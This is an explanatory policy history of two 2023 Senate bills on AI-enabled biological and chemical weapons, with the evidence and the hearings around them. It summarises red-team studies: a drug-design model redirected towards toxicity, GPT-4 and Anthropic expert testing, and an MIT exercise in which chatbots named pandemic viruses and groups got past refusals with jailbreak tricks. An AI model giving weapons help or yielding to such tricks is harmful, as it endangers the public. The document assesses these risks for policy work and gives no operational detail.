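# Ted Budd's 2023 bills on AI and biological weapons: their context and reception

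## Warnings about AI and biological weapons before July 2023

Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, entered the US Senate in January 2023 and sat on the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (the HELP Committee) that year. On 18 July 2023, he and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the same committee, introduced two bills on what the government should do about people who use artificial intelligence to help make biological weapons (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2023).

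Budd led the Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act, which would have required the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write a strategy against the misuse of AI, particularly for biological or chemical weapons. Markey led the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, which would have directed the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, the HHS official in charge of preparing for health emergencies, to assess the risks that advances in AI might pose and report to Congress.

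The Office of Senator Ted Budd offered two scientific studies as background in *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, one on software that designs drugs and the other on chatbots. The studies describe different dangers, and much of the later argument about AI and biological weapons depends on distinguishing them.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, posted *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* in June 2023 and revised it late that year (Sandbrink, 2023). The paper distinguished large language models from what he named biological design tools. Large language models, such as the ones behind chatbots, are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and write. Biological design tools are trained on biological data, such as protein sequences, and predict or design molecules.

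Language models help people who lack expertise the most, because they can pull scattered knowledge together, explain it at the user's level and bring up points that a beginner would not know to ask about. The worry is that they might let more people do what only a few specialists can do now. Design tools matter most for people who already have skills and a laboratory. Such people might use them to make something worse than anything in nature, which would raise the maximum possible harm without adding many people who could cause it. In Sandbrink's worst case, chatbots make advanced design tools usable by non-experts.

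How far a chatbot can lower the barrier depends on what holds novices back. They partly lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists rarely write down. Sandbrink thought a chatbot would do little to teach the muscle memory of handling laboratory equipment, but might help more with small undocumented adjustments that an expert could explain if asked, and with problems that involve several specialities. His main historical case was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons although its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink suggested that tailored advice might have helped the cult overcome some of its mistakes, but acknowledged that the group also failed for other reasons.

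The two worries also call for different remedies. In 2023 a small number of companies built the leading language models, and they could test a model before release and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Developers of design tools, in universities and companies, often published them for anyone to download, which left no one able to refuse such requests. Sandbrink therefore put much of his hope in gene synthesis screening, in which makers of custom DNA check their orders and customers, because any design must be physically made before it can hurt anyone.

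He called the risks "still largely speculative", and the design tools of the time could produce only proteins with fairly simple, single functions. A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. By August 2026 scientists had used AI to create new viruses. In a public radio report on that work (Riddle, 2026), Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described the project as responsible but saw no real governance in place to prevent misuse of the technique.

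### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxicity

The older of the two studies that Budd's office cited dealt with design, though in chemistry. It came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company was invited in 2020 to speak at an international conference on chemical and biological weapons about how AI for drug discovery might go wrong. Sean Ekins, its chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to test this on their own software.

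That software generates candidate molecules and scores them, normally rewarding predicted activity against a disease target and penalising predicted toxicity. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins that reproduces the published paper, describes how the team rewarded predicted toxicity instead and steered the search towards compounds resembling a known nerve agent. In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were existing chemical warfare agents that had not been in the training data. Many others were new and predicted to be more toxic than the known agents.

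Nobody made any of the molecules, and their toxicity figures were a model's predictions. Urbina and Ekins decided not to refine the list further after seeing it. The study showed that nothing in a commercial design model limits it to medicines, and that redirecting it toward poisons took little time or money. It did not examine whether a chemist could produce the molecules, or address the stability and delivery that a weapon would require. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in those programmes, things that looked possible in theory had repeatedly proved impossible in practice. She thought regulation was premature until someone showed that the technology made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins accepted the difficulty but thought that generating hazardous candidates so quickly could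 still speed up a weapons effort.

The step from chemistry to biology is also large. A nerve agent is a single small molecule, and a model can score it on a few properties. A virus is a far larger system whose spread depends on how it behaves inside living hosts, which the team's toxicity scores did not measure.

The paper appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. King's College London presented it as new in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a 24 March notice about a co-author on its staff. Ekins lists contact about the paper with the White House science office and the National Security Council that same month, a June talk to the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate export controls on weapons materials, and an August invitation from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Parts of the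 executive branch had therefore known of the paper for more than a year when Budd introduced the bills.

### What officials heard in the spring of 2023

On 8 March 2023, Jason Matheny warned the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that AI might be used to design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". Matheny was president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) gave the committee eight recommendations, the last of which was to invest more in biosecurity because of this risk. Matheny cited no study to support the warning.

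In the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny discussed language models separately from biological weapons. He urged special caution about releasing the models as open-source software, but because of misuse in general. Budd was not a member of that committee. In April Matheny connected the two subjects when he told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that applying "some of these large models" to biological weapons, among other things, posed grave risks, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023).

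The most detailed public evidence on chatbots at that point came from OpenAI, which sold one. The company released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a long account of the model's hazards, the *GPT-4 System Card*. More than 50 outside experts had tested the model for OpenAI, some of them as a red team, people who act as an adversary to find weaknesses. For nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, the testers researched a set of questions with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the information GPT-4 provided would be most useful to people without formal scientific training.

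OpenAI reported serious weaknesses in the same pages. GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that could set an attacker back, and longer answers contained more errors. The testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. OpenAI also stressed that making a weapon takes more than information, and that access to GPT-4 would not be enough by itself.

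The time GPT-4 saved is hard to assess because OpenAI published neither the number of questions nor the times. OpenAI's conclusion was about novices, but its testers were specialists, who, unlike novices, know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. In *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gaulkin (2023) noted that there had been no rigorous comparison of GPT-4 with other methods. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who spent about ten hours testing the model for security risks, told him, "I didn't think it was that scary." John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for someone seeking such weapons.

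OpenAI has since become more cautious about its own products. When it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it chose to apply the safeguards it reserves for "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model needed them.

### The classroom exercise at MIT

The second study that Budd's office cited was barely a month old. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an exercise from an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. ("Dual-use" describes research that can be used for good or harm.) Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four. Each group had a choice of chatbots, including GPT-4, and one hour to try to get the help a non-expert would need to cause a pandemic.

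By the end of the hour, the chatbots had named four viruses that scientists regard as possible pandemic threats, explained in general terms how laboratories obtain such viruses, pointed to published protocols, and provided information about commercial suppliers and services. Safeguards did little to prevent this. The chatbots gave most answers freely, two groups got past occasional refusals with tricks already circulating online, and the third group met no refusals.

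Soice and colleagues described their study as a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records or repeated prompts. The participants had already heard experts talk about biological risk, and they could use search engines on their own devices during the hour. Nobody attempted any laboratory work. Soice and colleagues also wrote that chatbots "cannot yet" walk non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic, mainly because the public knows so little about which agents would succeed.

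The larger gap in the MIT exercise is that it had no comparison group. Researchers use the word *uplift* for how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other sources, usually the internet alone. Measuring it requires a result for each. Suppose eight groups in ten finish a planning task with a chatbot. The chatbot has added little if seven in ten finish it with a search engine, but almost everything if none do. The MIT exercise measured only how groups did with chatbots, and only loosely, since some of what they learned may have come from their own searches. Sandbrink objected that no comparison group had looked for the same information on the internet, and called for studies designed to measure the difference. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, from early 2024, has as one of its design principles for testing that risk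 from AI should count as improvement over existing resources. RAND and others ran experiments with comparison groups only after the bills had appeared.

The exercise is good evidence that chatbots' refusals of dangerous requests were easy to avoid in June 2023, because an observer can see whether a chatbot refuses without needing a comparison group. Soice and colleagues also make a wider forecast, that language models will put pandemic agents within wide reach once scientists credibly identify such agents. This forecast assumes that a lack of information is the main thing stopping people, which the one-hour exercise could not test.

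### How Budd's office used the studies

Some of these limits were already missing from news coverage before the studies reached the Senate. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023), published on 16 June, described the MIT participants as undergraduates, although the paper describes them as "non-scientist students and instructors". It also stated that genetic engineering and AI had together "dramatically reduced" the skill, money and time needed for a catastrophe.

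A month later the Office of Senator Ted Budd described each study in a sentence or two. It dated the chemical study to 2019, three years too early and a year before the company received its invitation. It correctly described the subject as chemical weapons, but wrote that the new compounds "were highly toxic". A model had only predicted their toxicity, and nobody had made them. The office attributed the MIT study to students. Students took part and their reports supplied the material, but Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer who works on biological threats, conceived the study and drafted the paper.

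Soice and colleagues had warned that AI threatens to let people without laboratory training "identify, acquire, and release" viruses, which refers to viruses already known to science. Budd's office wrote that chatbots can help such people "develop" viruses. This is the most important change, because "develop" suggests making something new, which no group in the classroom did or tried to do.

Budd's office concluded only that the papers suggest a "potential" for AI to serve in developing chemical and biological weapons, which was milder than its summaries of them. Evidence of this kind can support that conclusion. It is also a fair reason to order a risk assessment, as Markey's bill proposed, but would have been a much weaker reason to impose rules on developers. Neither study showed AI designing a biological agent, although Matheny had described that danger in his March testimony and it is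 the natural reading of Budd's own phrase, "AI-generated threats like biological or chemical weapons".

The Office of Senator Edward Markey referred to "increasing warnings" that AI might let malicious actors design dangerous weapons "with limited technical knowledge", but cited no studies. The statement combined two worries, one about new weapons and the other about untrained attackers. A month earlier, Sandbrink had described this combination as possible once language models and design tools converged.

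## The two bills, who backed them and what the committee kept

The strategy bill would have had HHS write a plan, and the risk assessment bill would have had it study how real the danger was. Neither would have regulated AI or required anything of the companies that build it. How much either would have achieved depends on its wording, because in US statutes "shall" normally creates a duty and "may" leaves officials a choice.

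### The strategy bill

Budd's bill S. 2346, *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (U.S. Senate, 2023), gave the HHS Secretary 180 days after enactment to send Congress a strategy for dealing with misuse of AI that threatens "national health security". The Secretary had to consult people who understand AI, along with developers of medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and other products for use in a health emergency).

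The bill required the Secretary's strategy to set out the department's duties and goals, with metrics for judging whether it had met them, and to identify gaps in public health capabilities and propose ways to close them. Those requirements would suit a plan for almost any emergency. The part specific to AI required the strategy to address at least two risks: the development of biological weapons, and the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment. Sandbrink expected biological design tools to contribute more than chatbots to the kind of design work involved in the second risk.

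The list does not include chemical weapons, although Budd spoke of "biological or chemical weapons" when he introduced the bill. The Secretary could add other risks, so the strategy might still have covered chemical weapons, but the bill did not require it to.

The bill also amended the statute that sets out ASPR's job to make the official responsible for coordinating federal responses covered by the new strategy. It set no date for revising the strategy and authorised no money, so HHS would have had to pay for writing it, and for closing any gaps it found, from funds it already had or could get from Congress later.

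### The risk assessment bill

Markey's Senate bill, S. 2399, the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, is shorter and adds one subsection to the same statute. It requires ASPR to "conduct risk assessments" and "implement strategic initiatives or activities" on whether advances in AI can be used to develop novel pathogens, viruses, bioweapons or chemical weapons. Its two examples of such advances are large language models and open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

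Markey's bill is broader than Budd's in two ways. It includes chemical weapons, and it covers accidents as well as misuse. It directs ASPR to consider whether AI could be used "intentionally or unintentionally", which would include a scientist who made something dangerous by mistake with a design tool.

The duties are looser, though, because ASPR "may" carry out two activities but doesn't have to. One is to regularly monitor and research biological risks that could suddenly kill very large numbers of people and do lasting damage to governments and economies. The other is to include a summary of the risk assessment in the National Health Security Strategy. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), an official summary of the bill, describes this as a coordinated strategy among federal, state and local bodies for public health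 emergencies.

Under the bill, the findings would reach Congress only through that summary, which was optional. The bill set no deadline and required no separate report. *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), by the law firm Akin, said ASPR would have to "issue a report on the potential risks", but ASPR could have met the bill's terms without sharing its assessments. Like Budd's bill, Markey's authorised no money.

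It also gave ASPR no power to obtain information from AI developers. ASPR could have tested open-source models without anyone's permission, but for the leading commercial models it would have had to rely on what companies chose to share, as OpenAI had with GPT-4, or on what an ordinary customer could see.

### Endorsements

According to the release from Senator Edward Markey's office, four organisations endorsed the risk assessment bill: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers), the Federation of American Scientists (a science policy group) and the Institute for Progress (an innovation policy think tank).

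The release quotes people from two of them. Divyansh Kaushik, an associate director at the Federation of American Scientists, argued that threats now often emerge from new technology in ways nobody anticipates, and that finding them early protects national security and public health. Alec Stapp, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, said the bill would make the country more resilient to biological threats. In his view, the spread of dual-use life science technologies means these threats now include engineered and accidental ones as well as natural outbreaks.

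Neither statement mentions AI or any evidence about it. They are arguments for monitoring emerging technology in general, and would have been about as strong whatever chatbots could do in July 2023. They are enough to support an assessment, but they are not evidence that the danger was already present.

Sponsors choose which endorsements to publish, so the list shows that four groups supported the bill but not how many others had doubts. The release lists no endorsers for Budd's own bill, and neither does *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2025), which announced that bill's reintroduction. The four groups may not have objected to it, and the senators may never have asked them.

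Inglesby, who heads the Johns Hopkins center, one of the endorsers, gave a fuller account of what he wanted when he testified on 8 November 2023 to a HELP subcommittee that Markey chaired. Nine days earlier President Biden had signed a broad executive order on AI that required several departments to study biological risks. In *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, Inglesby welcomed the order but pointed out that its studies did not have to go to Congress, would not recommend legislation and did not clearly put the worst biological risks first. He asked Congress to commission a rapid report on whether the order was enough, and thought ASPR was the logical office to oversee it.

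That request is close to the purpose of the risk assessment bill, but it also called for speed and a report to Congress, which the bill's text did not. Inglesby had endorsed the bill, which covered only assessment, but he wanted Congress to go much further. He asked for laws requiring developers of models with serious dual-use risks to red-team them, for a government agency to audit those models, and for compulsory screening of DNA orders. He noted that the executive order required companies to report the results of any red-teaming they did, but did not require them to do it or specify what the government could do if a model failed.

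In his opening statement at the hearing (U.S. Senate, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, 2024), Markey urged Congress to pass the risk assessment bill, which he credited to himself "with Senator Budd". He did not mention the strategy bill. Roger Marshall of Kansas, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, called biosecurity his biggest concern about AI and said any new rules should not destroy innovation. He repeated the risk assessment bill's phrase about developing novel pathogens "intentionally or unintentionally" but did not name the bill. Budd was a member of the subcommittee, but the record does not list him as present.

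### Press coverage and the House companion

The bills drew brief notices in the trade press. FedScoop's *Senators propose new bipartisan AI legislation focused on national health security* described the strategy bill as giving HHS broader responsibilities than the other bill. In *Senators Want Assessment of AI Created Biosecurity Threats*, on the technology news site MeriTalk, Burgan reported the 180-day deadline. She also wrote that the strategy would deal with biological and chemical weapons, which is closer to the senators' description of the bill than to its text.

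Both articles quoted only the sponsors. Independent praise or criticism of either bill by name is hard to find. The lack of criticism does not imply approval, because bills calling for an agency study place no burden on outsiders and so rarely provoke opposition.

Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced the risk assessment bill in the House on 18 July with Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican. The bill was H.R. 4704, according to its official text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023). Akin gave the number as H.R. 4702, which belongs to a bill on DNA synthesis that Eshoo introduced the same day. Apart from headings, the House and Senate versions of the risk assessment bill give ASPR the same instructions.

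Eshoo made a stronger claim than the Senate sponsors. In a statement that Vote Smart archived as *Reps Eshoo, Crenshaw Introduce Bill to Address AI Threats on Biosecurity*, she said that without safeguards, AI "can be used to design new, lethal biological agents" or to bring back historical pathogens. Budd had said only that the country "may face the real prospect" of such threats, a claim that better fits the evidence of the time.

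The House bill had three Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics tracker, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023). It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee's health subcommittee on 21 July, the last step recorded in LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023). Congress Docket (2023) lists no action on the Senate strategy bill after its referral to the HELP Committee on 18 July. It also lists none after 19 July on the Senate risk assessment bill, which the senators announced on 18 July and formally introduced the next day.

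### Section 407

Part of the idea moved faster in a larger pandemic preparedness bill, S. 2333, which would have renewed the main US law on health emergencies. Its sponsors were Democrat Bob Casey, Republican Mitt Romney, and the two leaders of the HELP Committee, Bernie Sanders and Bill Cassidy. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2023) described Section 407, which dealt with AI, as "drawing from" the risk assessment bill and did not credit the strategy bill.

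Section 407 took the work away from ASPR and required the HHS Secretary, within 45 days of enactment, to seek a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the government, to study how AI might endanger health security. The Academies would have had two years from the date of the contract to report to Congress. HHS would then have had one more year to report on what it had done to monitor and reduce the risks that the Academies described.

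The change made the bill weaker in some ways and firmer in others. ASPR, the office that plans for health emergencies, would have done the assessments itself and could have continued them for as long as the law stood. Section 407 provided for one study, by outsiders, of a technology that was changing quickly. But it set deadlines and required both reports to go to Congress, whereas Markey's bill had left even a summary optional. The Academies could also judge HHS's preparations more independently than HHS could.

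The study had to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, including ways that AI might help protect against them, with attention to open-source models. It also had to describe each agency's responsibilities, find gaps and recommend improvements. Those tasks resemble the contents of Budd's strategy, so some of his bill's substance survived even though Markey's office credited only the other bill. The main difference is that Budd wanted a plan from the Secretary, with goals and metrics that Congress could hold HHS to, while the Academies could only recommend. Section 407 had no funding of its own, although the same bill authorised $52 million a year for regional high-containment laboratories.

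The committee approved the pandemic preparedness bill on 20 July 2023 by 17 votes to 3. AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, reported that Rand Paul, Mike Braun and Tommy Tuberville voted against it and that Markwayne Mullin voted "present". The committee had 21 members, so Budd must have voted for it. The committee also adopted two amendments he sponsored with Democrats, one on the national stockpile of medical supplies and one on a programme to prepare for emerging pathogens.

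The committee had replaced the bill's entire text with a substitute by the time Sanders reported it to the full Senate on 6 September. The U.S. Senate's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (2023) contains both versions, and section 407 is the same in each. The section was therefore already in the bill when Casey introduced it on 18 July, so its drafters had settled on a National Academies study before Markey formally introduced the bill that the section drew on.

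### Why the pandemic preparedness bill failed

The bill went no further than the Senate's calendar and died when that Congress ended in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the section as defunct in its entry *Pandemic Preparedness and Response Act, Sec. 407* (2023).

The clearest obstacle was in the House, which would have had to pass the same text. The Senate bill had support from both parties, but a day before the Senate committee's vote, the House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved two competing bills on party-line votes and rejected a Democratic alternative. Richard Hudson, a North Carolina Republican, led both House bills. This is only part of the explanation, because Congress still had almost eighteen months to negotiate.

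AAMC's account gives no sign that section 407 was contentious. Much of the Senate committee's discussion concerned an amendment from Paul to ban federal funding in China for gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities. The committee rejected the amendment. The AI study seems to have failed because the bill containing it failed, so its failure is little evidence of whether senators would have supported it alone.

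### The Securing Gene Synthesis Act

In the same week, Markey and Eshoo introduced a bill that would have bound private companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023), H.R. 4702, would have required HHS to issue regulations making companies that sell custom DNA, and manufacturers of the machines that produce it, screen for misuse. HHS would have weighed the costs and benefits of different rules before issuing the regulations, then verified that companies complied. Federal agencies and anyone receiving federal funds would have had to buy only from verified suppliers, and an organization that broke the rules could have lost its federal research funding. Congress Docket's *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023) lists Markey's Senate version as S. 2400.

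The case for this bill depended much less on what AI could do than the case for the AI bills, which was based on a danger that HHS still had to measure. Screening is useful whether a design came from a chatbot, a specialised model or a textbook.

Budd took a more cautious approach to DNA. He and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, introduced S. 2356, described in the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper's *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (2023). HHS already had voluntary guidance for DNA makers, which Hickenlooper's office said had not changed since 2010. The bill directed HHS to update the guidance, ask the public which sequences should cause concern, review the industry and give companies technical help.

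The committee chose the voluntary approach. Section 405 of the pandemic preparedness bill gave HHS a year to update the guidance and included the same public consultation, industry review and technical help as Budd and Hickenlooper's bill. Markey's office presented the section as drawing on the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, but it omitted the compulsory screening that was central to that act.

Biden's executive order directed officials to require recipients of federal life science funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Markey said the order advanced measures from his bill, in a statement included in *Brownley Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*, from the Office of Congresswoman Julia Brownley. Inglesby told Markey's subcommittee that, as he understood it, the order covered only federally funded buyers because the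 executive branch had no authority over anyone else. He said only Congress could close that gap, and cited a poll in which 61% of Americans supported doing so and 12% did not.

Companies selling synthetic DNA still did not have to screen orders for hazardous sequences in January 2026, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The group credits the Securing Gene Synthesis Act with first proposing mandatory screening and supports a successor from Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Rocco's *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describes the successor as setting mandatory standards for companies that make or sell synthetic DNA.

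On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy requiring recipients of federal life science funding to buy from certified DNA suppliers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of AI models or design tools.

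## Amodei's Senate testimony and the argument of late 2023

On 25 July 2023, a week after Budd and Markey introduced their bills, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI might soon allow many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes Anthropic as aiming to lead by example in making AI systems safer and more controllable.

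Amodei spoke to the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Neither Budd nor Markey belonged to it, and nobody mentioned their bills, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The testimony came too late to have prompted the bills. Amodei said Anthropic had already briefed a number of government officials, whom he did not name, so a senator could have heard of its findings earlier. Budd's office had cited two studies, neither by Anthropic, and Markey's had cited none.

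### Anthropic's study and the forecast

Amodei testified that some steps in making a biological weapon take specialised knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that this helps prevent attacks. Over the previous six months, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had studied whether AI could supply that knowledge. They found that the AI tools of the day could fill in some of the steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". If models kept improving as expected, Amodei said, there was a substantial risk that they could fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years.

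In the written version of his testimony, Amodei added that the risk would arise "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", a passage quoted by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn in *Propaganda or Science* (2023). His forecast was therefore about what models could do without safeguards, and would not be disproved if a well-guarded chatbot refused to help in 2026.

Amodei's claim went further than the MIT classroom exercise, which had not compared chatbots with the internet. But the senators could not check it, because he did not tell them which steps the models could fill in, how often they succeeded, or how the experts had established that a search engine would have failed. There was good reason to keep these details private, since they could help an attacker, but without them listeners had to rely on a company's judgement of its own products and those of its competitors.

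Anthropic published slightly more detail the next day, in a post that 1a3orn also quotes. Experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of the company's models. The models sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, though infrequently in most of the areas studied. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone, but that the effect was "likely small today". Amodei had not given the subcommittee that estimate in his spoken testimony. 1a3orn asked whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same information online. This was not clear from the post.

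Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the hearing, praised Anthropic for hiring specialists to test its models and contrasted it with a company that had used graduate students. Amodei agreed that testers need a very high level of expertise. Experts can judge whether a model's answers are correct, but they are poor stand-ins for the untrained attackers Amodei was worried about. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 had the same problem.

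Amodei's argument also depends heavily on extrapolation. Anthropic had found that larger models were more capable, and it expected them to improve further once they could use software tools. That supports a forecast of better models, but the steps they still failed at in 2023 might have been a harder kind of task than those they could already do. Amodei also drew a conclusion about attacks from evidence about knowledge. By his own account, scarce knowledge was only one of the things keeping people safe, so a model that removed that barrier would leave others in place, including the laboratory work.

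### How the senators responded

Blumenthal repeated Amodei's warning in stronger terms. He told the hearing that a number of the witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that the time might be shorter. Amodei was the only one of the three witnesses who gave a timeframe for biological misuse during the hearing, and his was two to three years. Blumenthal later spoke of AI that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own". In his answer, Amodei distinguished the biological risks, which he expected in two to three years, from those of truly autonomous systems, which he expected later, though perhaps not much later.

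The other witnesses were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio wanted non-profit organisations where AI researchers would work on countermeasures with specialists in national security and in biological and chemical weapons. Russell proposed that regulators force companies to withdraw any system that broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons.

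Bartz's Reuters report that day, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, gave the impression that senators from both parties shared Amodei's main concern. The transcript only partly supports this. Blumenthal, a Democrat, was the only senator who discussed biology. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, chip factories in Taiwan and the pay of Kenyan workers who had screened text for ChatGPT. Amy Klobuchar asked about fake election videos and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. Bartz quotes Hawley on making sure AI is good for Americans, but that remark comes from a passage on workers, children, consumers and national security. The hearing showed that both parties agreed Congress should regulate AI, but gave little evidence of how many senators were worried about biological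 weapons.

Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do immediately. Amodei again called for testing and told senators to "really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024" for the biological risks.

### Amodei's remedies and the bills' deadlines

Amodei made three recommendations. First, he wanted to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the servers that hold finished models, to keep the technology from hostile governments and criminals. Second, he wanted every new and more powerful model to pass safety tests before its release, including tests by outside organisations and government security experts. Third, he asked Congress to fund the science of measuring what models can do, through the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers access to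 computing power. He said that without good measurement, regulators would be a mere rubber stamp.

Budd's and Markey's bills contained nothing like Amodei's first two recommendations. They did not restrict the supply of chips or require anyone to test a model, and HHS could not have used them to delay a release. The risk assessment bill comes closest to the third, since it would have had officials study the danger, but it provided neither money nor access to companies' models. The strategy bill addressed how well the health system would cope with an attack, which Amodei left out. Better vaccines and public health capabilities would help even where safety tests cannot, such as when a model has already leaked or an attacker never used one.

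The bills also had very different timetables. If Congress had enacted them on 18 July 2023, the day the senators announced them, Budd's strategy would have been due 180 days later, on 14 January 2024. Under section 407, the part of the pandemic preparedness bill on AI, the 45 days for seeking a contract with the National Academies would have ended on 1 September 2023. The Academies would then have had two years, followed by one year for HHS.

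That is the fastest possible case, and no bill becomes law that quickly. The slowest case is enactment on 3 January 2025, when that Congress ended. Amodei's forecast of two to three years covers 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026.

| Document | Due if enacted 18 July 2023 | Due if enacted 3 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HHS strategy (strategy bill) | 14 January 2024 | 2 July 2025 |
| National Academies study (section 407) | 1 September 2025 | 17 February 2027 |
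| HHS report on its response (section 407) | 1 September 2026 | 17 February 2028 |

The dates for section 407 assume that HHS signed a contract on the 45th day, and that the Academies and HHS each used all the time allowed. At the latest, Budd's strategy would have arrived three weeks before Amodei's period began. The Academies' study would at best have arrived during that period, and HHS's response would have arrived after it ended. The risk assessment bill has no row because it set no deadline.

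The drawback of an early deadline was that officials writing a strategy in January 2024 would have had almost no experiments with comparison groups to draw on, and the bill did not require them to revise it later. The Academies would have had better evidence but might have delivered it too late to be useful. For a risk that Amodei expected within three years, a quick first strategy with regular updates would have been better than either, but none of the bills required one.

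### Executive Order 14110 and Markey's hearing

President Biden acted before Congress did, signing Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order identified the risk that AI could make biological weapons substantially easier to design, produce, acquire or use. In written testimony the following week, Inglesby described the agencies' tasks under the order. NIST was to write guidelines for red-teaming and for auditing models' harmful capabilities, and the Department of Energy was to build tools for evaluating models' capabilities in biology. The Department of Commerce would require companies developing the most powerful models to report their protections for those models and the results of any red-team tests. The Department of Homeland Security had to report to the president on AI's potential to help make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon had to commission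 a study of the biological risks.

The order therefore partly met Amodei's second and third recommendations, though it did not require companies to test. It also covered much of what Markey's bill would have required ASPR to assess, but gave that work mainly to security departments. Inglesby noted that the reporting rules applied to companies but not to other groups, such as universities, that might one day build powerful models. He preferred a rule based on what a model could do, whoever had built it.

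President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The bills would have required less than the order did, but their requirements would have been harder to remove because a president cannot revoke a statute.

On 8 November, Inglesby asked Markey's health subcommittee for new laws and a rapid risk assessment, citing two dangers that he thought deserved top priority: AI that made it easier to recreate viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and AI that helped someone create an entirely new pandemic agent. As evidence, he wrote that he had been briefed on early technical studies by non-governmental teams and found them "quite worrying", but he did not name the studies. Congress again heard a well-informed witness's conclusion without the data behind it, although Inglesby also said that the risks clearly needed more study.

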